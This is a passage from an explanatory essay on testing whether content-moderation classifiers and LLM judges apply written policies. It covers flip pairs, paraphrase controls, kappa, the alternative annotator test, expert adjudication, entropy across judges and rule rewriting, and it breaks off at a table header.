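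The comparison with the underlying models is more informative. Training gpt-oss-120b to apply policies raised its multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points. On two older moderation datasets, each with one set of instructions, the same training raised F1 by only about 2.5 points. This suggests that the training mostly improved how the model handles policies, though accuracy and F1 gains are hard to compare. The multi-policy test also doesn't require the policies to conflict. A text can violate a spam policy and comply with a violence policy without any change in how either defines its category, so multi-policy accuracy can't replace the PSS.

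OpenAI again concedes that dedicated classifiers can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and warns that running gpt-oss-safeguard on all of a platform's content takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers internally to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines.

### Training on one policy and testing on others

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies five policies to the same images. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images. Each pair consists of a picture and a copy in which an image-editing model has removed the harmful part and left the rest alone, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labeled the images under each policy, from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss. The share labeled unsafe rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5.

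The cross-policy protocol trains a model on one policy and tests it on all five. After ordinary fine-tuning on L1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 100 on L1 and 0 on each of the others. But every image is safe under L1, so the model had only one answer to learn. The result shows how completely fine-tuning can stop a model from using the policy, but it is weaker evidence of how training on a normal policy generalizes.

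Training on L5 is a better test. It raised the model's score on L5 from 70.3 to 84.4 and slightly raised its scores on L3 and L4. The score fell from 47.5 to 40.7 on L1 and from 20.6 to 19.2 on L2. Piao and colleagues call this a severe drop, but the untrained model was already doing badly on both. After training on L4, the model lost 12 points on L5 and gained 15 on L1. Scores generally moved less with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers instead of training it on supplied ones.

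Scores on the five policies aren't directly comparable. The benchmark uses accuracy for L1, which has no violations, and F1 for the rest. F1 depends on the share of violations, and labeling every image unsafe gives an F1 of about 74 under L5. GLM-4V-9B labeled every image unsafe even under L1, where it scored 0, yet its 73.4 under L5 was the highest of the eleven models in the main comparison. A PSS would expose this, and it can be computed from the benchmark's existing labels.

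SafeEditBench also provides an outside check on PolicyShiftGuard, because a different team wrote the benchmark's policies. Song and colleagues report that their training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on SafeEditBench from 48.7 to 61.7, so at least some of what PolicyShiftGuard learned carries over to policies from another source.

PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, the text benchmarks that Pham and colleagues used, also supply a policy with each case. But supplying different policies for different cases is a weaker test than changing the policy for the same case. A message that threatens someone is likely to violate whatever policy comes with it, so a classifier may guess the label from the message alone. A tester can measure how well such guessing works by running the same cases without the policy. If F1 barely falls, the benchmark barely tests whether the classifier uses the policy, and the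 tester needs to add flip pairs.

### Two control tests

A high PSS shows only that a classifier changes its answer when it should, because every policy change in a flip pair also changes the label. Two control tests check whether the classifier also keeps its answer when it should. In one, the tester paraphrases the policy, which should change no labels. In the other, the tester makes a small substantive change, which should change the labels of exactly the cases it affects.

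The table applies both to the insult policy, using invented edits. Dana, Lee and everyone addressed as "you" have posted, but the mayor has not.

| Message | Original policy | Paraphrase | Insults to absent people count | Repeating an insult always counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a joke." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Your reply is a joke." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The mayor is a clown." | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
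| "Dana called Lee a halfwit, and she should apologize." | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

It is hard to paraphrase a policy without changing its meaning. For example, replacing "anyone who has posted" with "every person who has posted" settles whether the policy covers insults to an automated assistant, which the original wording left open. It helps to have someone who hasn't seen the classifier's answers check that both versions mean the same thing.

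When the author changes the substance of the policy, any examples affected by the change have to be updated too. The insult policy gives "The minister is an idiot" as an example with label 0. If the author extends the policy to absent people but keeps that label, the policy contradicts itself. If the author changes the label to 1, the classifier can copy it for the remark about the mayor without using the definition. The tester can run the test once with the corrected example and once without any example of this kind to see whether the definition alone is enough.

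An example with invented numbers shows why both control tests matter. A tester extends the policy to cover absent people, which changes the correct labels of 40 out of 1,000 messages. The classifier had all the old labels right. After the edit, it changes 30 of the 40 labels that should change and 48 of the 960 that shouldn't, so only 30 of its 78 changes are correct. Its accuracy under the new policy is 94.2%, lower than the 96% it would have scored by ignoring the edit.

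Suppose paraphrasing the policy changes the labels of 45 of the same 1,000 messages. This 4.5% rate is close to the 5% of unaffected messages whose labels changed after the edit, so most of the unwanted changes were probably caused by new wording in general. If the paraphrase had changed almost nothing, the tester would instead suspect that the classifier applied the edit too broadly, perhaps by treating insults to arguments as insults to absent people. Running the original policy twice shows how many labels change by chance. A paraphrase that changes no labels in a sample of 300 messages could still change about 1% of labels overall.

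Paraphrase sensitivity is a practical problem for current classifiers. Zentropi advises customers to rework their policies when they move from the first CoPE model to the second, because the best phrasing can differ between the two. If so, two wordings with the same intended meaning can produce different labels. The new model also scores lower on sexual content (81, down from 95), and the company suggests fixing this by writing a policy that matches the customer's labeled data. A customer who does this needs separate data to test the policy.

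### Policies that a program can apply

These benchmarks are limited mainly by the kind of policy they use. In PolicyShiftBench, a program can compute every label from the answers to a set of questions about the image. Some of these questions require judgment, such as whether a picture counts as art, but the three vision-language models answer them before any policy applies, and the answers stay the same when the policy changes. The flips therefore test whether a classifier can find the relevant clause and apply its logic.

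The insult policy could take the same form: block if the message belittles someone, that person has posted, and the writer isn't repeating the insult to report it or object to it. A tester could build hundreds of flip pairs by changing the last two conditions. None of them would help with "You absolute muppet. See you at eight," because it's unclear whether that message belittles anyone. A classifier with a PSS of 100 on such pairs could still label banter in a way the policy's author would reject.

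CoPE's training data has a similar restriction. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided policies that depend on a writer's intentions or on whether a claim is true, and they required an F1 agreement of at least 0.9 between labels for the same policy. This restriction makes sense because contradictory labels don't teach a classifier to read the policy unless the policy determines the label. But it also excludes many of the cases in Hart's penumbra, where someone has to decide what a general word should cover.

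Flip pairs can include policies that require judgment. One version of the insult policy could count a message if its writer meant to express contempt, and another could count it if a newcomer to the thread would take it as contempt. The remark about the muppet plausibly gets 0 under the first version and 1 under the second. No program can compute those labels from a list of features, so people have to supply them, and the test is reliable only to the extent that those people agree.

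## Agreement with expert adjudicators

All of these tests compare a classifier's labels with reference labels. Almost any careful reader can supply the reference label for a clear case, but a disputed case needs an adjudicator, someone with the authority or expertise to settle it. The adjudicator's label can be evidence of different things, depending on who the adjudicator is and what the tester asks and shows them.

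### How adjudicators make reference labels

To test how well a classifier applies a policy's text, it is better to use adjudicators who know online forums well but learned the policy by reading it. The policy's author also knows what she meant but never wrote down, and this can affect her labels. Suppose the insult policy's author labels banter 0 because she never wanted to stop friends from teasing each other. A classifier that follows her text and returns 1 then loses a point because of an intention that isn't in the text. The author has the authority to settle any case, so she can rule on those the adjudicators can't settle.

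Adjudicators should see everything the policy makes relevant, such as the conversation before the message, but nothing that hints at the answer. That rules out the classifier's label, the other adjudicators' labels and, for constructed cases, the label the writer intended.

The adjudicators should also label alone at first. A discussion afterward can correct slips, such as when someone has missed that the mayor posted in the thread, but it can also lead people to defer to the most senior or most confident person. Labels agreed on in discussion are no longer independent, so any measure of agreement should use the labels from before the discussion.

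It helps if each adjudicator writes down the clause that decided the label, because the labels alone don't show whether a disagreement is reasonable or a mistake. Suppose one adjudicator gives "You absolute muppet. See you at eight" a 1 and cites the clause on name-calling, while another gives it a 0 because nothing in the message implies contempt. Both labels are defensible. If the second adjudicator had instead justified the 0 by writing that the target never posted, when the target had, the disagreement would come from a factual mistake.

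Adjudicating only the cases where the classifier and the original label differ saves money, but it can never lower the measured agreement. Suppose a classifier and an expert disagree on 40 of 200 messages, and a second expert, who sees only those 40, sides with the classifier on 10. Agreement rises from 80% to 85%, but nobody has rechecked the other 160 messages, and the classifier and the first expert may both have been wrong on some of them. The second expert should therefore also get a random sample of the 160, mixed in with the 40 disagreements.

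### What the policy says and what the adjudicator thinks right

An adjudicator can reasonably give different answers to "Does this message violate the policy?" and "Is this message insulting?" Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labeling prescriptive if it asks people to apply one belief, written down in guidelines, and descriptive if it asks for their own beliefs. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. The team believes most dataset creators haven't deliberately chosen either approach, so their labels neither show a range of opinion nor consistently follow a rule.

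In prescriptive labeling, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. In descriptive labeling, it may be what the researcher wanted to find, but it may also come from carelessness, and the researcher can't tell which from the labels alone.

The team randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and all of them labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group with only a short definition. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

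| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group was told to apply criteria, but its members agreed no more than the people giving personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Asking people to follow a definition apparently has little effect if the definition leaves most of the judgment to them. The insult policy is longer than a short definition but much shorter than typical moderation guidelines, so its author shouldn't assume that readers will apply it rather than their own idea of an insult.

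High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since detailed guidelines can lead twenty people to the same mistake. As Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, no guidelines cover everything, so some personal judgment remains even in prescriptive labeling.

### Text and purpose

Adjudicators who set their own opinions aside can still disagree about how to read a rule. Hart's ban on vehicles in the park is a popular way to study this. *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* analyzes answers to an online game by David Turner, in which players read the rule and some instructions for interpreting it, then judge whether various things violate it. In its data, 36,902 players gave 9,432 different sets of answers. Only 11.7% of players gave the most common set. The next two sets, given by 8.5% and 6.5% of players, differed from each other only on whether a broken-down tank in a war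 memorial violates the rule.

Counting complete answer sets, as the essay does to prove that people can't agree even on a trivial rule, exaggerates the disagreement. If a game had 20 questions, each with a 90% majority, and people's answers were independent, only 12% of players would side with the majority every time. The 11.7% is compatible with broad agreement on most individual cases. The data does show that people who find every answer obvious will usually disagree with each other on at least one case, which is a good reason to have several adjudicators.

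*Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* looks at why people disagree about the rule "no vehicles in the park". Participants saw two possible vehicles at a time. Some chose the better example of a vehicle, others the worse violation of the rule, and others the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the meaning of the words and the intention behind the rule influenced the judgments about violations. The method also ranks the cases, which would be useful for insults because adjudicators may find it easier to say which of two messages is the worse violation than to label either of them. However, a ranking doesn't show which messages violate the policy.

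In survey experiments on similar rules, people gave a rule's text more weight than its purpose when the two conflicted. For example, if a house bans shoes to keep the floor clean, brand-new shoes violate the rule's text but not its purpose, and muddy bare feet do the reverse. Across several rules, about 62% of participants saw a violation in cases like the new shoes, and about 22% in cases like the bare feet. When a restaurant banned dogs because one had bothered the customers, participants split almost evenly on whether a guide dog violated the ban. In a later experiment, participants favored the text only when they were also asked separately whether the person deserved blame.

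The insult policy has both kinds of conflict. "You're an idiot," said in a play rehearsal, meets the text's definition of an insult but does no harm. An insult to somebody who reads the thread every day but has never posted does harm, yet the text permits it. A tester can ask adjudicators for two labels, the one the policy's text requires and the one they would choose themselves. If the survey result carries over, letting them record their own view should also make them read the text more strictly. Only the first label should count toward the classifier's score. Cases where the two labels differ are worth showing to the policy's author.

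### Cohen's kappa

Once an expert and a model have labeled the same cases, the simplest measure is the share on which they agree. Its weakness is that two labelers who pay no attention to the messages will also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept the same overall share of 1s and 0s but assigned them at random. In an invented example, an expert and a model label 200 messages under the insult policy:

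| | Model flags | Model allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert flags** | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| **Expert allows** | 15 | 100 | 115 |
| **Total** | 75 | 125 | 200 |

The expert and the model agree on 160 of the 200 messages, or 0.80. The expert flags 42.5% of the messages and the model flags 37.5%. By chance, both would flag 0.425 × 0.375 = 0.159 of the messages and both would allow 0.575 × 0.625 = 0.359, so chance agreement is 0.519. Kappa is (0.800 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.58.

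Now suppose violations are rare. The expert and the model flag the same 5 messages and allow the same 155, the expert alone flags 20, and the model alone flags another 20. They still agree on 160 of the 200. But each flags only 12.5% of the messages, so chance agreement is 0.125² + 0.875² = 0.781, and kappa is (0.800 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.09. The model finds only 5 of the expert's 25 violations, and the expert allows 20 of the 25 messages the model flags. A model that never flagged anything would agree with the expert more often, on 87.5% of messages, but its kappa would be 0.

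Both kappas are also uncertain. A common approximation for the standard error is √(agreement × (1 − agreement) / n) / (1 − chance agreement), which gives 0.06 in the first example and 0.13 in the second. The 95% intervals are about 0.47 to 0.70 and −0.17 to 0.34, respectively, so 200 ordinary messages provide little information about agreement on a rare category.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are, even if the model behaves the same way. In the first example, the model catches 71% of the expert's violations and flags 13% of the messages the expert allows. With those same rates on a forum where the expert flags 5% of messages, agreement would rise to 0.86 but kappa would fall to 0.28. So a kappa from borderline cases, nearly half of which may be violations, can't be compared with one from ordinary traffic. Kappa also doesn't show whether the model flags too much or too little,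 so it makes sense to publish the four counts next to it.

Fleiss' kappa, which Röttger and colleagues used, corrects for chance agreement when each case has more than two labels. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing or when the labels have an order, such as mild, moderate and severe.

### Why experts are the yardstick for the model

A kappa of 0.58 could be excellent or poor, depending on how well experts agree with each other on the same cases. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with the majority label, so even a person wouldn't get a perfect score against it. A model's score is therefore hard to judge without knowing what a person would score.

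Suppose half of the messages are violations and two experts each mislabel a random 10%. Both are right on 81% of the messages and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% and their kappa is 0.64. A model that also mislabels a random 10% will have a kappa of 0.64 with either expert. A tester who required a kappa of 0.80 would reject this model even though it is as accurate as the experts, and only a model that made no mistakes would pass.

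The calculation assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent. If both learned the policy from the same trainer and misread a clause in the same way, their agreement will overstate their accuracy, and a model that applies the clause correctly will appear less accurate than they do. Adding an adjudicator with different training is one way to check for shared mistakes.

### The alternative annotator test

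Comparing two kappas by eye doesn't show whether a difference is just noise. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a language model can take a human annotator's place. It checks whether the model matches the rest of a group about as well as each member does:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of cases, and so does the model. The team found that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.
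2. The tester sets one person aside, say Ann. For each case, the tester works out what share of the others gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as Ann.
3. The model gets a point if its share is at least as high as Ann's. Ann gets a point if hers is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
4. The tester divides each total by the number of cases. This gives an advantage probability for the model and one for Ann.
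5. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the model's probability is greater than Ann's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that the model is cheaper.
6. The tester repeats this for every person and adjusts for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The team suggests an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

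Suppose three adjudicators label 100 messages. Ann matches the other two better than the model does on 12 messages, the model matches them better on 8, and Ann and the model tie on 80. Counting ties for both, Ann's probability is 0.92 and the model's is 0.88. The difference of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.045. If the allowance ε is 0.2, the model beats Ann, because the difference is 3.6 standard errors below the allowance. It doesn't beat her if ε is 0.1, because the difference is then only 1.3 standard errors below.

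Passing therefore means the model is probably not much worse than a person, where ε sets what counts as "much worse". In the team's experiments, every model failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and almost all passed when it was above 0.3. The larger allowance for experts makes sense for someone deciding whether to pay for them, but less sense for someone testing a classifier, because it is most lenient when the reference labels are best. The tester should choose a small ε before seeing the results.

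A more serious problem is that when violations are rare, a model can pass without catching any of them. Suppose 5 of the 100 messages are insults, all three adjudicators label every message correctly, and the model never flags anything. The model does worse than Ann on the 5 insults and ties with her on the other 95. The difference is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.022, so the model passes, even with ε at 0.1 and after the adjustment for several tests. Something similar happened in the team's data on a question about the quality of summaries. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model that did well also gave it nearly always. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels. A test set with plenty of cases on both sides of the boundary also avoids the problem.

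The team tested six models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results varied widely within a dataset, though. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about color but did poorly on questions about shape. A forum should run the test separately for each clause of its policy, because a model could match the adjudicators on name-calling but not on repeated insults.

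For a forum with only one expert, the team suggests recruiting less expert annotators and testing whether the model matches the expert better than they do. This comparison is easy to abuse, since a model can look good next to careless annotators. The team therefore asks researchers to describe their annotators and report how well they agree.

The original test requires the same people to label every case. Omar and colleagues, who include all three designers of the original, removed this requirement in AltRA-Test. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of cases with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per case with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by at most 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.78, the mixed labels need at least 0.758. The allowed drop shrinks as human agreement rises,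 so the test is stricter when the reference labels are more reliable. The model that never flags anything also fails this test. In the example with 5 insults, replacing one of the three labels per case with that model's lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95, though part of that increase may come from having five chances to pass. So even fairly recent models fail about half the time, and whether they pass depends mainly on the task. The team recommends the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared judgment for a model to match.

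### Boundary cases at Google

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how a team at Google Ads uses expert labels for borderline ads. A language model first labels a large number of ads using a written description of a category, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so labeling a random sample would waste most of the experts' time. The team instead groups similar ads into clusters, keeping flagged and unflagged ads separate. Where a flagged cluster overlaps with an unflagged one, the model probably can't reliably tell which ads belong in the category. The team sends experts pairs of very similar ads that the model labeled differently.

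The model labels the two ads in each pair differently, but the experts may decide that both are clickbait, or that neither is. These pairs may therefore not be true minimal pairs, even though they look like them.

The team randomly divides the expert labels into one set for evaluating the model and another for training it further, then repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving. The post gives these kappas for two tasks, one easier and one harder:

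| Compared with the experts | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, trained on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, trained on crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, trained on expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The crowd labels covered about 100,000 ads per task, while the expert labels used for training numbered only a few hundred. Training on the expert labels worked much better than training on the crowd labels for the larger model (3.25 billion parameters), but made almost no improvement in the smaller one (1.8 billion).

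About 40% of the ads in the final expert sets were violations. If both experts in a pair flagged that share, a kappa of 0.81 means they agreed on about 91% of ads, and 0.78 means about 89%. That is impressive for ads selected because they were hard for a model to classify, and it suggests that many of them are clear to people who know the policy.

Krause and Chang mention a convention under which any kappa above 0.4 is acceptable. The larger model met that standard on the easier task with 0.56, but was still far from matching the experts' 0.81. The post calls the experts' agreement the ceiling for the model. That is reasonable for models this far below it, although a model that made fewer mistakes than the individual experts could exceed it.

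The comparison between crowd and expert labels doesn't show how much selecting borderline ads helped, because the expert training sets also had better labels and a much larger share of violations. The evaluation on the harder task used only about 150 ads, so its kappas have a standard error of roughly 0.08. The team also split the expert labels at random, so the scores measure how well the model handles familiar kinds of borderline ads, not new kinds.

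### How many people should label each case

Google's ad team used pairs of experts. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) ask how many raters each case needs for a comparison of two models to give the same result when repeated. They built a simulator from datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets, then varied the number of cases from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per case from 1 to 500.

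The usual one to five raters per case were often too few, and reliable results that reflect the range of opinion often needed more than ten. The best way to divide a fixed number of labels between cases and raters depended on the measure. More cases helped more than extra raters when comparing models with the majority vote, but capturing the range of opinion required extra raters. With the right balance, about 1,000 labels could be enough. A forum could use them to label 333 messages with three raters each, or 50 messages with 20 raters each.

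A majority label from only a few raters is especially unreliable for borderline cases. If 60% of all qualified people would flag a message, the majority of three randomly chosen raters will allow it 35% of the time. This falls to 32% with five raters and 25% with eleven. If 95% would flag the message, three raters get the majority label wrong less than 1% of the time. A sensible plan is to start with three raters per message and add more only where they disagree.

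Most of the simulator's data consists of people's own opinions, which vary more than experts' readings of a detailed policy, so Korn and Welty's figure of ten is probably too high for prescriptive labels from trained adjudicators.

### When the experts disagree

When experts disagree about a case, there may seem to be no correct label to measure a classifier against. A majority vote doesn't answer this objection. A 3–2 vote on "You absolute muppet" produces a label, but another five experts could easily have voted the other way, so a classifier that returns the minority label hasn't clearly made a mistake.

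The objection applies only to the cases on which experts disagree. The ad experts agreed on about nine in ten borderline ads, and that agreement is still meaningful even though they disagreed on the rest. The disputed cases still need to be handled, and there are two reasonable ways to do it.

One way to handle disagreement among adjudicators is to keep the whole distribution of their labels. If six of ten adjudicators flag a message, the reference is 0.6, and a classifier that outputs probabilities does best by giving about 0.6. A classifier that has to give a single label can match at most 60% of the adjudicators on that message. The tester can use this limit to calculate the highest possible score. Suppose the adjudicators are unanimous on 150 messages and split 6–4 on 50. The best possible average agreement is (150 + 0.6 × 50) / 200 = 90%, so a classifier that scores 85% is 5 percentage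 points below the maximum.

Keeping the distribution of adjudicators' answers works well when the labels are descriptive. It fits a policy less well, because if ten adjudicators split six to four, the four may have missed a clause, and a classifier shouldn't get credit for predicting their mistake. Ten labels also give only a rough estimate, since a share of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.15. The tester should use the adjudicators' recorded reasons to correct obvious slips before keeping a distribution.

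The other option is to mark the case as undecided and leave it out of the accuracy score. "Undecided" means that competent readers couldn't settle which answer the policy requires. It differs from R in the insult policy, which is a correct answer when the conversation doesn't show whom a message is about. A tester can improve any score by calling the difficult cases undecided, so the rule for doing that, such as fewer than four of five adjudicators agreeing, has to be in place before anybody sees the classifier's answers. The tester should also report the share of messages left out. For example, if a classifier matches the reference on 153 of 170 decided messages and another 30 are undecided, the tester should report both the 90% accuracy and the 15% of messages it leaves out.

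A forum that has to act on its messages can leave a case "undecided" only temporarily. Someone with authority eventually has to rule on whether affectionate name-calling counts. The forum should then add the ruling to its policy as a new clause or example, and later tests can hold classifiers to it. Applying the ruling to earlier results would be unfair, because the classifier was working from a policy that didn't contain it.

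## Does the text itself settle new cases?

Disagreement among adjudicators makes it harder to set a reference label, but it is useful to the policy's author because it may mean that the text leaves the case open. A tester can measure how often this happens by comparing several readers' labels. This test needs no reference labels, but it needs many readers and messages, so researchers mostly use language models as readers.

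### Entropy across readers

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure the disagreement on each case with Shannon entropy. If p is the share of readers who chose a label, then:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum covers every label that at least one reader chose. Entropy is 0 bits when everyone agrees and 1 bit when the readers split evenly between two labels. Five judges can split in three ways:

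| Split | Calculation | Entropy | Pairs of judges who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | −1 × log₂ 1 | 0 bits | 0 of 10 |
| 4–1 | −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 4 of 10 |
| 3–2 | −0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 6 of 10 |

With five judges, a 4–1 split has about three-quarters of the entropy of a 3–2 split, so one judge who missed a clause can make a clear message look doubtful. A small panel can also hide real doubt. If 80% of competent readers would flag a message, five randomly chosen readers will be unanimous about a third of the time.

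Testers usually average the entropy over many cases, and the average depends heavily on how many are borderline. If five judges agree on 950 messages and split 3–2 on another 50, the average is only 0.05 bits. It therefore helps to also report the share of cases without consensus.

### Five judges and 56 rules

A study by He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The original rules are for choosing between two responses. The team rewrote each one as a requirement for a single response, such as supporting freedom and equality. Five freely available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

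For 20 of the 56 rules, the five judges lacked consensus on more than half of the conversations. For two of these rules, they lacked consensus on more than 85%. One requires a response to clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

Counting every case with at least one dissenter exaggerates the disagreement, as it did when Gomez and colleagues compared 35 versions of a classifier. If the five judges each misapplied a perfectly clear rule at random in 13% of conversations, at least one would still dissent in half of them. Random mistakes are a much less plausible explanation for the 85%, since each judge would have to be wrong about 32% of the time.

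The rewording may have created some of the ambiguity. A soup recipe neither recognizes a right to equality nor denies one, so one judge could decide it breaks the reworded rule and another that it complies. The original rule was only for choosing the better of two responses.

Results for the equality rule also depend on whether the model or the instructions vary. In another experiment, He and colleagues gave a single model twelve different instructions on how to read each of the 56 rules. The equality rule was the most stable, with an entropy of at most 0.029, even though five models' readings of it constantly differed. Much of that disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between the models' defaults, which the reading instructions did not reproduce.

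### Telling the judges how to read

The twelve instructions come from American law. Under "Narrow", the reader stays close to the rule's wording, and under "Broad", the reader follows its purpose. The other ten adapt more specific conventions that judges use to interpret statutes. To test whether prescribing a way of reading makes different models agree, He and colleagues ran the five judges on 5,000 conversations with the five highest-entropy rules, once without a reading instruction and once with each of the twelve.

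For all five rules, average entropy was highest or nearly highest without an instruction, but the benefit of adding one varied by rule. Most instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only one had a positive net effect on the rule about humanity's benefit. The net effect is the average fall in entropy where the judges had disagreed, minus the average rise where they had agreed. This measure puts that rule at a disadvantage because it gives the few conversations where the judges had agreed as much weight as the many where they had disagreed.

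Allowing fewer ways of reading a policy can raise the entropy of the verdicts, although He and colleagues argue that it can only lower entropy or leave it unchanged, at least if models follow the instructions. If nine of twelve readings permit a response and three prohibit it, entropy is 0.81 bits. An instruction that keeps three readings of each kind raises it to 1 bit. A policy's author therefore has to test a reading instruction on that policy.

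A policy writer could add this line to the insult policy, "Judge a remark by what it implies between these speakers, not by its literal words." The judges would then probably agree on label 0 for "You absolute muppet. See you at eight." An instruction to go by the literal words would probably produce just as much agreement, but on label 1. Entropy would fall either way, so it can't be used to choose between the two instructions.

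### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

The other remedy is to change the rule. He and colleagues define the best ruleset as the one that minimizes this sum:

largest entropy over all scenarios + λ × penalty for an undesirable revision

The penalty can reflect the number of edits, the length or the readability of the new text, and λ sets its weight. Nobody can check every scenario, so the experiments used average entropy over a small set of difficult conversations instead of the largest entropy. The readers were one model, Qwen2.5-32B, under the twelve reading instructions. The first method was a loop:

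1. A smaller model sees the rule and three conversations that divided the readers, and proposes ten revisions.
2. The judge applies each revision to the difficult conversations under all twelve instructions.
3. The revision with the lowest average entropy becomes the starting point for the next round.
4. The loop stops when a round lowers the average by less than 0.01, or after ten rounds.

The second method trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning. Agreement between the readers counted for 80% of the reward, and similarity to the original wording for 20%. The team then measured entropy on 5,000 conversations not used for the revisions. The table gives the best revisions among those that most of seven human annotators considered faithful to the original.

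| Subject of the rule | Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | Respect | Not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect | Not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
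| Threats to humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are large, but in the first three revisions they may come from an easy change. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it met the original rule. It obviously doesn't promote torture, so it meets the revised rule. The revision settles the many conversations that have nothing to do with torture, which lowers average entropy even if readers still disagree about a violent novel. An author should therefore also measure entropy on the cases the rule is meant to address.

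The final test used new conversations but the same judge and reading instructions that had guided the revisions. The results don't show that five different models would agree on the new wording.

Revising a rule to minimize disagreement can also change what it requires. The prompted loop turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes positive behavior. Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. The annotators rejected the prompted revisions overall but accepted most of those from reinforcement learning, which used the reward for similarity. Someone who knows the rule's purpose still has to approve the new text.

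### Scenarios built from conflicting values

Ordinary conversations rarely test a specification's text very hard, so Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) constructed difficult ones in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three language models write requests that force a choice between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The team also produced versions in which the user clearly favors one value. Filtering left over 410,000 scenarios, from which the team selected a more varied set of over 300,000.

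Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value in a pair, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). It then matched every answer to a point on the scale. The disagreement score uses the standard deviation of these points:

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

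Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high when the standard deviation of the answers' scores on a value was 1.5 or more, which guarantees that at least two answers are three or more points apart. For example, scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.96, while scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 have one of 0.49. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

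To link disagreement to a particular text, the team checked the OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the full document and judged every answer. An answer failed if at least two of them found it non-compliant or could not tell. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
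|---|---|---|---|
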